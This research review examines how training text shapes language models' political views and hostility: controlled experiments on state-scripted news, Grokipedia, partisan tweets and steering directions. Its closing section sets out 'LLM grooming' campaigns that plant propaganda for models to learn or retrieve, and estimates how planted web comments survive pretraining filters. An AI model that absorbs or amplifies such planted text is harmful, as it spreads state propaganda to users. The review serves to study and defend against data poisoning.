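Ceron and colleagues found a match between models' stances and their training data, but it could have arisen even if the political documents had no effect. To find out whether a text changes a model's views, a researcher has to change the text, keep everything else the same and train again. An audit of a finished model cannot show this, because there is no copy trained without the text to compare it with.

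### What a sound training experiment needs

The experimenter starts with identical copies of one model. One copy trains on the political text. Another trains on control text, which should match it in language, subject, period and length but lack the feature under study. The control is necessary because extra training changes a model's answers whatever the text is about. If each copy then gets a score for how it answers political questions,

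effect = (score after political text − starting score) − (score after control text − starting score)

The starting score cancels out, so the effect is the difference between the two trained copies' scores. The choice of control text therefore determines what the experiment measures. If one copy were trained on party speeches and the other on recipes, the difference would include the effect of training on any political text.

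Training on different amounts of political text shows whether the effect grows with the amount and how little text is enough to produce it. The test questions should not repeat sentences from the training text, since a model can recite a statement without being able to use it. Ideally the experimenter also repeats each training run, because two runs on the same text in different orders produce slightly different models.

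The wording of the prompts has to stay fixed too. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) gave seven open models 200,000 invented descriptions of people to imitate. The models then answered the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places respondents on an economic and a social axis. Their positions shifted considerably with the description, without any retraining. Adding an explicitly right-wing, authoritarian cue moved all seven models in that direction. Researchers who change the prompts along with the training data could easily mistake this kind of shift for an effect of training.

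### The first experiments on partisan text

Shangbin Feng and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment in 2023. They continued pretraining separate copies of two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news outlets and the discussion site Reddit. On the Political Compass test, the models generally moved towards the politics of the text, but most shifts were small.

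The team then trained the RoBERTa copies to detect hate speech and misinformation. Copies earlier trained on left-leaning text were better at recognising hatred aimed at groups such as Black or LGBTQ people, while those trained on right-leaning text were better at recognising hatred aimed at white people or men. When detecting misinformation, the copies tended to be stricter about material from the other side's media. Political text could therefore affect a moderation tool even if the tool never produces a political opinion. RoBERTa and GPT-2 are tiny by current standards and cannot hold a conversation, so the size of these effects is weak evidence about modern chatbots.

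### Training a model on Chinese state news

The third study by Waight and colleagues comes closest so far to testing how state propaganda affects a model during pretraining. They used Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, partly because it had seen very little Chinese and so was unlikely to have already learned much from Chinese state media.

Three copies of the model continued pretraining on different Chinese texts:

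- newspaper articles that the government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
- ordinary web pages from CulturaX, matched by length, after the team had removed pages that overlapped with state-coordinated media

The second group is the most useful control. Both sets of news articles come from the same controlled press, so a difference between them points to the scripting rather than the Chinese language or newspaper style. However, the topic matching used categories as broad as "business and finance", so two matched articles could cover quite different events.

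Each corpus held 41,517 documents, from which the team drew 64,000 training examples of up to 512 tokens. They saved a copy of the model after every 6,400 examples, so each corpus produced ten copies, each trained on more text than the last. They then gave all the copies and the original model the same short post-training on 6,706 instructions, most of them in English.

The team asked every copy 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o compared each answer with the original model's and chose the one that reflected more positively on China. The win rate is the share of pairs in which it chose the retrained model's answer, so 50% would mean no difference.

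After 6,400 scripted examples the win rate was close to 80%. All three corpora made the answers more favourable, including the ordinary web pages, but scripted news had the strongest effect. Some of the movement therefore came from reading Chinese text of any kind. The answers to one question, after 64,000 examples, show how far the copies had drifted apart:

| Extra pretraining | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" (translated and shortened) |
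|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| Ordinary web pages | Yes, with a government led by the Communist Party |
| Other state-controlled news | No, it is a unitary socialist state with a hybrid political system |
| Scripted news | No, its socialist system "fully reflects people's democracy" |

Other answers were less clear-cut. When asked whether local elections in China are fair, the copy trained on web pages answered that they are and that China has a multi-party system. The copy trained on unscripted state news also answered that the elections are fair, but that the government may influence the results.

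Answers about other countries changed much less than answers about China. The effect also carried over into other languages. After training on scripted news, answers changed most in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with the simplified Chinese of the articles, and somewhat less in Korean. English answers also changed, but less than Chinese ones.

The team repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, and scripted news again made answers about China more favourable, with some effect in other languages. The result also held when they changed how many parameters the training could adjust, and when they used a different scoring method in which GPT-4o rated each answer separately.

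### How certain the 80% is

A win rate from 144 questions has a margin of error. Treating the questions as independent gives

standard error = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 144) ≈ 0.033

95% interval = 0.8 ± 1.96 × 0.033, or roughly 73% to 87%

This range is far above the 50% expected by chance, so the shift is clearly real for this model. However, the questions are not fully independent, because many use one template with different names filled in. If they carried only as much information as 72 independent questions, the interval would widen to about 71% to 89%, still well above chance.

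Comparisons between corpora are less certain. If another corpus had a win rate of 70%, the difference of 10 points would have a margin of error of about 10 points, assuming the two results were independent. The margin is probably narrower because both copies answered the same questions. A gap of that size at one dose could still be noise, so the ranking of the corpora is more convincing when it recurs across doses and in the second model.

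The interval also leaves out variation between training runs, because the team trained only one copy of Llama 2 on each corpus in the main experiment. The ten doses come from successive stages of the same run, so they do not count as ten repetitions. The Llama 3.1 experiment provides some reassurance about variation between runs.

A win rate counts how often an answer is more favourable, so it could reach 100% even if every answer became only slightly more favourable. But the autocracy answers show that some changes were large, and the separate ratings confirm that scripted news raised the share of answers that reflected positively on China.

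The team didn't test fewer than 6,400 examples, so the smallest number that would have an effect is unknown. The first 6,400 had already raised the win rate to about 30 points above chance, out of a possible 50. A few hundred articles might have had a noticeable effect, or almost none.

### How far this is from training a commercial model

The 6,400 examples contain at most 3.3 million tokens, compared with roughly 2 trillion in Llama 2's original pretraining. During the last part of its pretraining, the model was trained only on scripted news, whereas an ordinary corpus mixes such articles with other text. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a commercial developer's model would shift as far if its corpus held the same share of propaganda.

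The scripted news also came late in training, which tends to give a text more influence. Waight and colleagues acknowledge this and present their experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism. They also used LoRA, a method that uses less computation by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged.

Llama 2's limited knowledge of Chinese probably also made it easier to influence. A model already trained on millions of Chinese pages about the government would have had more material to compete with the scripted news. The effect of that news shrank when the team translated the same post-training instructions into Chinese. Commercial developers use many more than 6,706 instructions, often in many languages, which could weaken the effect further.

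Most of these differences suggest that the experiment overstates what the same articles would do in a commercial corpus. Others suggest that it understates the effect, because a commercial model is trained on copies of the same script throughout pretraining, and larger models memorise repeated text more readily. The experiment shows that state-scripted news can make a model's answers more favourable to the government, and that it does this more than other news from the same press. It does not show how large the effect is in ChatGPT or Claude. Measuring that would require training two large models from scratch, one with the state media and one without, which is extremely expensive.

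### Adapting models to Wikipedia or Grokipedia

Text from sources other than propaganda departments can also change how a model handles politics. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) compared Wikipedia, which volunteers write, with Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that the AI company xAI generates with its model Grok. Earlier research had found that Grokipedia's political content and sources were further right than Wikipedia's.

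The team selected 52,304 political articles that exist in both encyclopedias. They trained separate copies of two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, on one encyclopedia's versions or the other's. The comparison is well matched because both sets of articles cover the same subjects. The team also used much more text than the Chinese experiment did, about 165 million tokens for the smaller model and 172 million for the larger.

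The models then took part in simulated debates on the Political Compass statements. Another language model played a user who argued for a fixed position over five turns, using left-wing or right-wing reasoning. Left-wing and right-wing users each defended both sides of every statement. For example, a left-wing user might oppose a tax rise because it burdens workers, while a right-wing user might oppose it as state overreach. A panel of models judged whether the tested model accepted the user's argument in its reply, and the panel's labels agreed well with those of human annotators.

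The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each model accepted arguments from left-wing users than from right-wing ones, after adjusting for the position defended and other features of the debate.

| Model | No extra training | After Wikipedia | After Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +16.2 | +13.1 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | +14.3 | +8.6 | +0.1 |

The choice of encyclopedia changed the gap by 14.4 points in the smaller model (95% interval 11.9 to 16.9) and by 8.5 points in the larger one (6.2 to 10.8). The paper describes the smaller model's preference as reversed, because its unadjusted acceptance rates favoured right-wing users after training on Grokipedia. The interval for the adjusted gap of −1.2 points includes zero (−3.5 to 1.0), so it is safer to say that the preference for left-wing users disappeared.

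These results also show why the control matters. Training on Wikipedia narrowed the larger model's gap by 5.7 points, about 40% of the 14.2-point change after training on Grokipedia. A researcher who compared the Grokipedia copy only with the original model would have attributed all 14.2 points to Grokipedia's politics.

The experiment measured how readily a model accepts a user's argument, not the model's own stance. A model could become more open to right-wing users and still give the same answer when asked for its view. The two encyclopedias also differ in style and authorship, so politics may not explain the whole difference. Each version of each model was trained only once. Even so, the shift appeared in both models and was large enough to matter to anyone choosing reference texts for a political chatbot.

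### Slant that spreads to other topics

Testing a model only on the subject of its training text can miss part of the effect. In 2024 Kai Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning (further training on a fairly small set of examples) could shift a model's views on subjects the examples never mentioned. They built a set of about 6,000 political questions on crime, the economy, gender, immigration, race and science, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. Fine-tuning a model on right-leaning answers about race, for instance, also affected what it wrote about the economy.

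Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked for the cause inside four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. For each topic, they trained one copy on the left-leaning answers and one on the right-leaning answers. They compared how strongly each neuron, a small computing unit in the network, responded in the two copies. They classed neurons with a large difference on all six topics as "general political neurons", which made up about 4.35% of the total. Another 0.65% differed only on particular topics.

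To test what the neurons do, the team recorded their activity in a right-leaning copy of the model and inserted it into the original while it was writing. Activity from the general neurons moved answers to the right across topics, while activity from the topic-specific neurons mainly moved answers on their own topic. When the team froze the general neurons during fine-tuning, the spread to other topics fell by 20% on average, so these neurons explain only part of it.

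This can happen even when the examples don't look partisan. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers to 200 economics questions. One version of the answers favoured free markets, another was left-leaning and a third was balanced. All were written in dry academic prose, under instructions not to mention parties or politicians, and they passed OpenAI's moderation checks.

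A judge model scored the political leaning of each answer before and after training. Training GPT-4.1 on the right-leaning economics answers moved it to the right on most other subjects, including criminal justice and the environment, and training it on the left-leaning ones moved it to the left. Its answers to everyday questions, such as planning a holiday, also shifted somewhat, though not every category moved. Its accuracy on a standard set of mathematics problems changed by no more than one percentage point, so a routine check of its abilities would not have revealed the political shift.

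Graham and colleagues also tested for extreme content with 85 questions probing hard-right views and 85 probing hard-left views. The scores run from 0, for no extreme content, to 1.

| Model | Hard-right questions | Hard-left questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 before fine-tuning | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| After right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| After left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |

The right-leaning version scored higher on both sets, so the table is hard to interpret as a simple shift to the right. The model may have given extreme right-wing replies to left-wing questions, or fine-tuning may have made it less restrained in general. The scores for political lean are better evidence that the slant itself spread.

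The team compared fine-tuning with placing five of the training examples in the prompt of the original GPT-4.1. The examples in the prompt moved the answers in the same direction as fine-tuning, but much less. GPT-4.1 must therefore already have associated free-market economics with conservative views on other subjects, and fine-tuning strengthened the association. It could have learned this in pretraining, since people who write in favour of lower taxes often hold other conservative opinions, and a model that has learned this pattern can predict their next sentence more easily.

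Cultural cues may have a similar effect. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to support teams from coastal American cities and another to support southern teams. On nine political questions, both copies gave a wider spread of answers than the original model, and some answers changed noticeably. Nine questions are too few to measure a political lean, and the wider spread is partly due to the copies being less consistent.

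All of these experiments fine-tuned models on small, uniform sets of examples, so they are most relevant to companies that adapt a model to their own material. A pretraining corpus contains writing on economics from every side, so the same 200 answers would have far less influence there.

### A partisan direction inside a model

If models learn political views in bundles, some trace of the bundle should be visible in their internal activity. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, looked for it in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. As the model reads a tweet, each of its 32 layers produces a list of 4,096 numbers, called the hidden state. Tam trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to predict the author's party from these numbers:

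probability of Republican = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of 4,096 weights, and b is a constant. The product w·h is a single number, so w defines a direction in the model's internal space. The probe rates hidden states as more Republican the further they lie along this direction, and as more Democratic the further they lie the opposite way.

The probe did little better than guessing in the earliest layers, but at layer 18 it reached an AUC of 0.935 on tweets it had not trained on. At that level, it would score a randomly chosen Republican tweet higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one 93.5% of the time. When Tam asked the model to name the author's party, it was right 64.4% of the time. The two figures measure different things, and many tweets are holiday greetings or other messages with no partisan content, but the model held more information about party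 than its direct answers showed.

Tam then broke the hidden states down into narrower features. One feature responded to Republican tweets on subjects as different as the tax authorities, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy policy, which fits the finding that slant can spread between topics.

A probe can find information that a model never uses, so Tam also changed the hidden state while the model was writing. With ŵ as the direction scaled to length 1, removing the partisan component gives

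h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

and steering the model towards one party adds or subtracts a multiple of ŵ. The size of the push was 15% to 30% of the length of the hidden state. Tam tried this on 150 prompts. Given the opening "Medicare for All would", the model steered left went on to describe comprehensive insurance for every American, and the model steered right called the policy a nightmare for taxpayers. Steering also changed the cities that the model recommended moving to, but not its advice on which car to buy. In some answers, the model attributed invented statements to real politicians and commentators.

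Tam calls the changes systematic, but the published examples are mixed. Steering left and steering right both produced arguments against repealing Obamacare. On adding seats to the Supreme Court, the left-steered answer quoted Barack Obama as opposing the idea, and the right-steered answer mentioned that Congress had changed the number of seats before, which is roughly the reverse of the parties' usual positions. Removing the partisan direction did not reliably produce neutral answers. For example, the Medicare prompt then led to a conservative argument. Tam suggests that partisanship may occupy several directions or reappear in later layers.

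The probe shows that this model represents political party in a form that can influence its writing. It does not show that the model is biased, since any model that predicts both parties' speeches well has to distinguish them. It also does not identify which text the model learned the distinction from, because Tam studied one finished model after post-training. Applying the same probe to copies of a model before and after training on matched political texts would show whether a particular corpus had shifted the model along the direction the probe measures.

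## Testing whether a model learns hostility between political groups

Partisan text can teach a model to favour one side and to feel contempt for people on the other. The experiments on partisan news and economics answers measured only which side the model favoured. A model that politely preferred lower taxes could get the same score as one that called everyone who disagreed a traitor.

| | Civil | Hostile |
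|---|---|---|
| Slanted | "The tax cut is the better policy, though its critics have a fair point about the deficit." | "Only a fool or a thief would oppose the tax cut." |
| Balanced | "Economists disagree about the tax cut, for these reasons." | "Crooks run both parties." |

A developer could therefore move a model to the exact centre of a political questionnaire and still have one that insults people.

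Psychologists distinguish between liking one's own group and disliking others. People readily favour their own side but often hesitate to harm the other side. Researchers therefore score language models separately on in-group favour and out-group hostility.

### Completing "We are" and "They are"

The main test of this kind is *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, *Nature Computational Science*, 2024), which covered 77 models. Each model wrote 1,000 usable sentences beginning "We are" and 1,000 beginning "They are", and a separate classifier labelled every sentence positive, neutral or negative.

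The team prompted base models with only those two opening words. Assistants tend to answer such a short prompt with the same few sentences, so the team gave these models a random sentence of web text as context and then asked for a sentence with the required opening.

The scores are odds ratios. If something has probability p, its odds are p / (1 − p), and the two scores are

in-group favour = odds that a "We" sentence is positive / odds that a "They" sentence is positive

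out-group hostility = odds that a "They" sentence is negative / odds that a "We" sentence is negative

A score of 1 means no difference. In the smallest GPT-2 model, 275 of the "They are" sentences were negative, compared with 139 of the "We are" sentences. Its hostility score is

(275 / 725) / (139 / 861) ≈ 2.35

The published odds ratio of 2.34 also adjusts for sentence length and variety of vocabulary. The paper reports such results as percentages, so it describes this ratio as "134% more likely". That percentage is the increase in the odds of a negative sentence. The share of negative sentences about doubled, from 13.9% to 27.5%.

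The 56 models given the bare prompt averaged 1.93 for in-group favour and 2.15 for out-group hostility. Human-written sentences from four web corpora scored 1.68 and 1.70 respectively. The difference from the human average was not statistically significant for most models, which fits the idea that models learn the pattern from ordinary web text.

A model can have a high hostility ratio without writing many hostile sentences. In Hu and colleagues' 2023 preprint, Google's Gemma 7B had one of the highest ratios, 8.42, but only 147 of its "They are" sentences were negative, about half as many as GPT-2 wrote. Its ratio was high because just 20 of its "We are" sentences were negative. Meta's OPT-30B wrote 359 negative "They are" sentences, but its ratio was only 1.87 because it was often negative about "we" as well. Anyone using this test should look at the counts as well as the ratio.

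Negative tone is also a loose measure of contempt. For example, the classifier counted a customer-service apology for inconvenience as a negative "We are" sentence. Some of the in-group favour could come from company websites, where companies describe themselves in glowing terms. After the team adjusted for differences in topic, 44 of 51 models still showed in-group favour and 37 still showed out-group hostility, so topic explains at most part of the results.

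### Training on partisan tweets

To test the influence of training data, Hu and colleagues further trained 12 small models from the GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ families on tweets by American partisans. They trained one copy of each model on Republican tweets and another on Democratic tweets.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| In-group favour | 1.86 | 4.61 |
| Out-group hostility | 1.83 | 6.50 |

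Both parties' tweets had this effect. A copy of GPT-2 trained on Republican tweets wrote "They are the evil Democrats who have failed America", and one trained on Democratic tweets wrote "They are just as despicable as Trump supporters". Hu and Kyrychenko's *Are AI models as divided as we are?* (2024) describes the trained models as three to five times more biased, but the pooled ratios in the table grew by factors of about 2.5 and 3.6.

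The team did not train a copy on non-partisan tweets, so the table doesn't show how much of the effect comes from partisanship and how much from Twitter's general tone. A second experiment helps separate the two. The team retrained the smallest GPT-2 on the same tweets after deleting some or all of the positive sentences about "we", the negative sentences about "they", or both. Deleting half made little difference. Deleting all the sentences of one kind reduced the scores further, and deleting all of both kinds brought them back to about the level of the original model or below it.

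The remaining text still consisted of partisan tweets, so the deleted sentences must have caused most of the increase. Deleting only half of them had a weak effect, which suggests that a filter has to catch nearly all such sentences to be useful.

However, the filter closely matched the test. It used a word list to judge the tone of sentences containing words such as "we" and "they", and the test then measured the tone of "We are" and "They are" sentences. A tweet saying that Democrats are destroying the country contains neither pronoun, so it would have stayed in the data. The experiment doesn't show whether the filtered copies still wrote with contempt about a party by name. It also didn't measure their positions on policy, so they may have become civil partisans or lost some of their slant too. (Whether developers should remove hostile text at all is a separate question, since a model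 may need examples of it to recognise it.)

These models are old, and the largest of the 12 had only 3 billion parameters. The experiment is good evidence that a small model can learn hostility from partisan posts, but it is a poor basis for estimating how much a current model would learn from them, especially if they were a small part of a large corpus.

### Tay, GPT-4chan and junk tweets

The failure of Microsoft's chatbot Tay is better evidence about releasing a chatbot without adequate safeguards than about training data, although it is often cited as proof that hostile text makes a hostile model. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day because users had led it to post racist and antisemitic messages. Some of the worst messages came from a function that repeated what users typed, which involves no learning. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack but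 did not publish enough technical detail to show how much of the rest Tay had learned from users.

In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about AI research, created GPT-4chan by fine-tuning the open model GPT-J on more than three years of posts from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board. He then used bots to post thousands of its messages on the board. The model reproduced the board's racist and abusive style, which shows that a model with 6 billion parameters can readily take on the tone of a hostile forum. But Kilcher did not compare it with a matched control or train it as an assistant afterwards.

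Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, ran a controlled experiment on social media text. They further trained four open models on either what they called junk tweets or control tweets, and made the comparison in two ways. In the first, the junk tweets were short and popular, and the control tweets were long and had received no likes, replies or reposts. In the second, GPT-4o-mini separated sensational tweets, including conspiracy theories and clickbait, from better-quality ones. All the resulting models then went through the same brief instruction training.

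The table shows how readily Llama 3 8B complied with harmful requests, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column is the junk score minus the control score.

| Junk tweets | Original model | After control tweets | After junk tweets | Effect of junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and popular | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 | 20.8 |
| Sensational | 61.4 | 83.8 | 84.4 | 0.6 |

The sensational tweets are the closest to inflammatory political text, but on this test the model trained on them did hardly worse than the model trained on their control. Training on either kind made the model much less safe. On a second set of harmful requests, the model trained on sensational tweets scored 8.4 points worse than the control model. For the other type of junk, tweet length seems to have mattered more than popularity. The gap on the first test was 28.6 points when only length varied and 6.4 points when only popularity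 varied.

The models also gave more answers associated with "dark traits" such as psychopathy on a multiple-choice questionnaire, but these scores were erratic. When the junk text was sensational tweets, Llama's psychopathy score was 25.8 after training on control text alone, 9.3 after training on a mix with 80% junk, and 46.1 after training on junk alone.

Complying with a harmful request is different from despising a political group, and Xing and colleagues did not test for political hostility.

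### Whether post-training removes the hostility

Most people use assistants rather than base models, so hostility in a base model might never reach them. Hu and colleagues found some support for this. GPT-4 showed no detectable bias, scoring 1.04 for in-group favour and 1.00 for out-group hostility. The base version of Llama 2 70B scored 4.67 for hostility, but the chat version scored 0.72, meaning it was, if anything, more negative about "we" than about "they".

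Part of this improvement comes from the prompts, because the base models received two words while the assistants received a context sentence and an instruction. The assistant version of Gemma 7B, which could handle both formats, had a hostility score of 8.66 with the two-word prompt and 1.27 with the longer one.

It is fairer to compare models with and without instruction training on the same bare prompt. For OPT, BLOOM and Pythia, Hu and colleagues found that instruction training lowered out-group hostility but had no clear effect on in-group favour. Pooling their sentence counts gives a hostility ratio of about 2.0 without instruction training and 1.7 with it. These are early models, and current post-training is far more extensive. Still, the comparison suggests that the difference between Llama 2's two versions overstates the effect of post-training.

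Some hostility also appears in real conversations. In two large collections of chats, the odds ratio for hostility was 1.57 in sentences written by models and 2.58 in sentences written by users. Users may have prompted the models' hostility by asking for an angry speech or pasting in a hostile article.

Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025) tested five newer assistants in *Us-vs-Them bias in Large Language Models*: GPT-4.1, DeepSeek 3.1, Gemma 2, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1. All five showed in-group favour, and all except DeepSeek showed out-group hostility. GPT-4.1 had the strongest in-group favour, at 84.83 out of 100, although GPT-4 had shown none in the earlier study.

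The scoring method may account for much of this difference. Hu and colleagues compared "We" sentences with "They" sentences, so a model that writes positively about every group scores close to 1. Prama and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate each set separately, so the same model could score high on in-group favour. GPT-4.1's ratings also differed from human ratings by 12.6 points on average. The result is therefore weak evidence that newer assistants have become more tribal.

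In *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in Chinese on ten models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B. They also measured toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language likely to drive someone out of a discussion. Toxicity is closer to contempt than negative tone is, because a sentence can criticise a policy negatively without being abusive, and a patronising stereotype can sound positive.

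Nearly all of the ten models were more negative about "they" than "we", but many of the odds ratios were only between 1.0 and 1.2. Instruction-trained models often had a smaller gap in tone, while the gap in toxicity was more persistent, typically 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer who checked only tone might therefore overestimate how much hostility post-training had removed. The study mostly covered social groups, defined by traits such as nationality and gender, so it provides little evidence about hostility between political parties.

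Hostility can increase when a user asks an assistant to adopt a political persona. Prama and colleagues found more bias with both American personas they tried than with the default setting. The conservative persona produced more out-group hostility, and the liberal one more in-group favour. The persona test cannot show whether the model learned this from real partisan writing or is exaggerating a stereotype of how partisans talk.

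Two earlier studies measured something closer to political slant than to hostility. In *Persona Setting Pitfall* (2024), giving GPT-4o a Republican identity lowered its estimated agreement with Democratic statements from +2.43 to −0.54. *I Am Not Them* (2024) also found that a Republican persona made ChatGPT reject liberal views, though the matching effect for a Democratic persona was not significant in one setting. Neither result shows contempt, because a person can reject every policy of the other party and still be polite about its voters.

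Further training can also undo the effects of post-training. The BLOOMZ models in the partisan tweet experiment had already received instruction training and showed no clear hostility at the start, but they did after training on the tweets. The tweets could have taught them new hostility rather than brought out hostility they already had. A better test for hidden hostility would train an assistant on neutral text and check whether hostility to political groups came back.

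The closest evidence on that question is about safety more generally. In Xing and colleagues' experiment, even the control tweets made Llama 3 more willing to comply with harmful requests. After training on the short and popular tweets, the model still did 17.4 points worse than the original on the first test, even when it was then given instruction training with ten times as many examples. A company that trains an assistant on its own collection of political posts should therefore retest it for hostility, whatever the original model scored.

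Removing the hostility from inside a model also looks difficult. Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, searched four open models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3 8B, for the internal connections that most affected the tone of sentences about "us" and "them". To measure a connection's effect, they replaced the signal passing through it with the signal from an altered prompt and estimated how much the tone changed. The connections behind in-group favour only partly overlapped with those behind out-group hostility, and further training changed which ones mattered. Interfering with the most important connections reduced the bias but also substantially damaged the models' general language ability.

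## Judging the threat from text planted for models to read

Partisan tweets and scripted newspaper articles were meant for human readers, and language models learned from them because they happened to be on the web. Some governments and contractors now appear to publish text mainly for models. There is fairly good evidence of these attempts, but much weaker evidence that planted text changes the political views a model expresses. The best-known experiment on planted text did not test for this effect.

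### The Pravda network

The largest known case is the Pravda network of pro-Russian websites. It is part of a wider operation that VIGINUM (2024), the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed and named Portal Kombat. The operation had at least 193 sites at the time, according to the news site The Insider. VIGINUM attributed it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Crimea. The EU imposed sanctions on the company and its founder in 2025, but the network was still active in April 2026, according to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026).

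DFRLab's *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025) describes a network of sites that seem to run without human editors. Software copies material from Russian news outlets and Telegram channels, translates it and republishes it. The network has no connection with the Russian newspapers named Pravda ("truth").

The usual figure for the network's output, 3.6 million articles a year, comes from *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), a report by the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation. The researchers counted 97 sites, picked ten at random and recorded what each published in 48 hours. The ten published 2,134 articles, but 1,112 of these came from the Serbian-language site. Without that site, the same method would give about 2 million articles a year.

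The American Sunlight Project thinks its estimate is too low, because the sample missed some of the busiest sites. One of these sites, aimed at the United States, published 3,474 articles in 48 hours. It is therefore fair to say that the sites publish several million articles a year, but many are copies or translations of one another, so the number of distinct texts is much smaller.

### Whether models are the intended audience

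The same report introduced the term "LLM grooming", which means publishing large amounts of propaganda online so that language models will learn or retrieve it. Its main evidence that the Pravda network does this is that the sites serve human readers badly. They have no search function, scrolling often fails, and the machine translation leaves obvious mistakes. The American site had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. The network's Telegram channels had a median of eight followers. Russian propagandists can build attractive websites for human readers, such as RT's, so the American Sunlight Project infers that attracting people is not the main goal of Pravda's operators.

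This is a reasonable inference, but the evidence is circumstantial. A site that tried to attract people and failed would also have few visitors. The operators optimised the sites for search engines, which could help them reach people as well as models. The American Sunlight Project also suggests that the operators may want to saturate the web so that people and other websites come across the material, or to make a claim more believable by having people see it in several places. Getting round sanctions on Russian outlets is another plausible motive.

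The timing is also weak evidence. The American Sunlight Project dates the network to February 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, puts the launch in April 2022, before ChatGPT existed, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*.

The clearest statement of intent comes from John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who produces propaganda in Moscow. According to Axios, he told a conference of Russian officials there that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The remark shows that Russian officials had heard the idea, but not why TigerWeb built the Pravda sites.

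LLM grooming overlaps with data poisoning, the deliberate placing of text in a training corpus to change how a model behaves. But LLM grooming also includes planting pages for chatbots to find through live web search, and much of the evidence that grooming works involves such searches. For example, in *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) attributed differences in how often AI assistants cited hostile-state sources mainly to how the assistants search.

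### Other governments and firms

Israel's intent is better documented than Russia's because it is written into a contract. In August 2025 Israel hired Clock Tower X, a consultancy run by Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign. The contract, filed with the US Justice Department, provides for "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites* identified at least 11 sites that look independent, though each carries a notice that Clock Tower X runs it on behalf of the State of Israel. Parscale confirmed he was trying to influence chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and said the sites correct false claims by Iran.

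Drop Site's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026) values the contract at $46.5 million and reports that most of the sites get a few hundred visitors a month. The American Pravda site had about as few visitors.

It is much less clear whether the spending has had any influence. Parscale's team said it was seeing success but declined to provide data. Drop Site concludes that the campaign is working, citing disinformation experts who reviewed its analysis of chatbot answers and training data. The Washington Examiner could not get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite any of the sites. Both findings could be right, since a chatbot may fetch a page for one question and not another, or repeat a claim without citing its source. Neither finding can show what a model learned in training.

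China's Glassbridge network is a less certain case. Its firms distribute state media and also publish press releases for paying clients. DFRLab found that Llama 3.1 405B could recite phone numbers and addresses from some of these releases, but this does not show that the firms were targeting models. Ordinary companies have a commercial reason to target models, and the American Sunlight Project describes a growing industry that tries to influence them much as search optimisation influences search engines.

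### What planted text has to survive

Publishing a page does not put it in a training corpus. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chances for one particular route, comments that outsiders leave on other people's web pages. They simulated the comments on copies of archived pages and did not post anything on real sites. Their estimate multiplies three probabilities:

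0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The first is the share of crawled pages that have comments, which the team measured on 181,857 pages from Common Crawl. The second is the chance that a comment remains after software extracts the page's plain text. The third is the chance that the page then passes the filters used for Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3. The filters lower the estimate the most. Only 28.8% of the pages passed the general rules, such as those on length and repetition, 40.4% of those passed the language checks, and 47.1% of the remainder passed the quality check.

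However, the filters removed pages with ordinary comments almost as often as pages with planted ones. About 7.2% of pages with ordinary comments passed, compared with 5.5% of pages with planted comments. Removing duplicate documents made no difference.

Graf and colleagues compare their 0.13% with Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. The comparison is rough. Somebody would have to try to comment on every page in the crawl to reach 0.13%, and a page with a planted comment of about 37 words counts as much as an entire Wikipedia article. But the 0.13% is a share of pages before filtering, while Wikipedia's 0.067% is a share of the finished corpus. Filtering discards most pages, so the planted share of the finished corpus could be higher than 0.13%.

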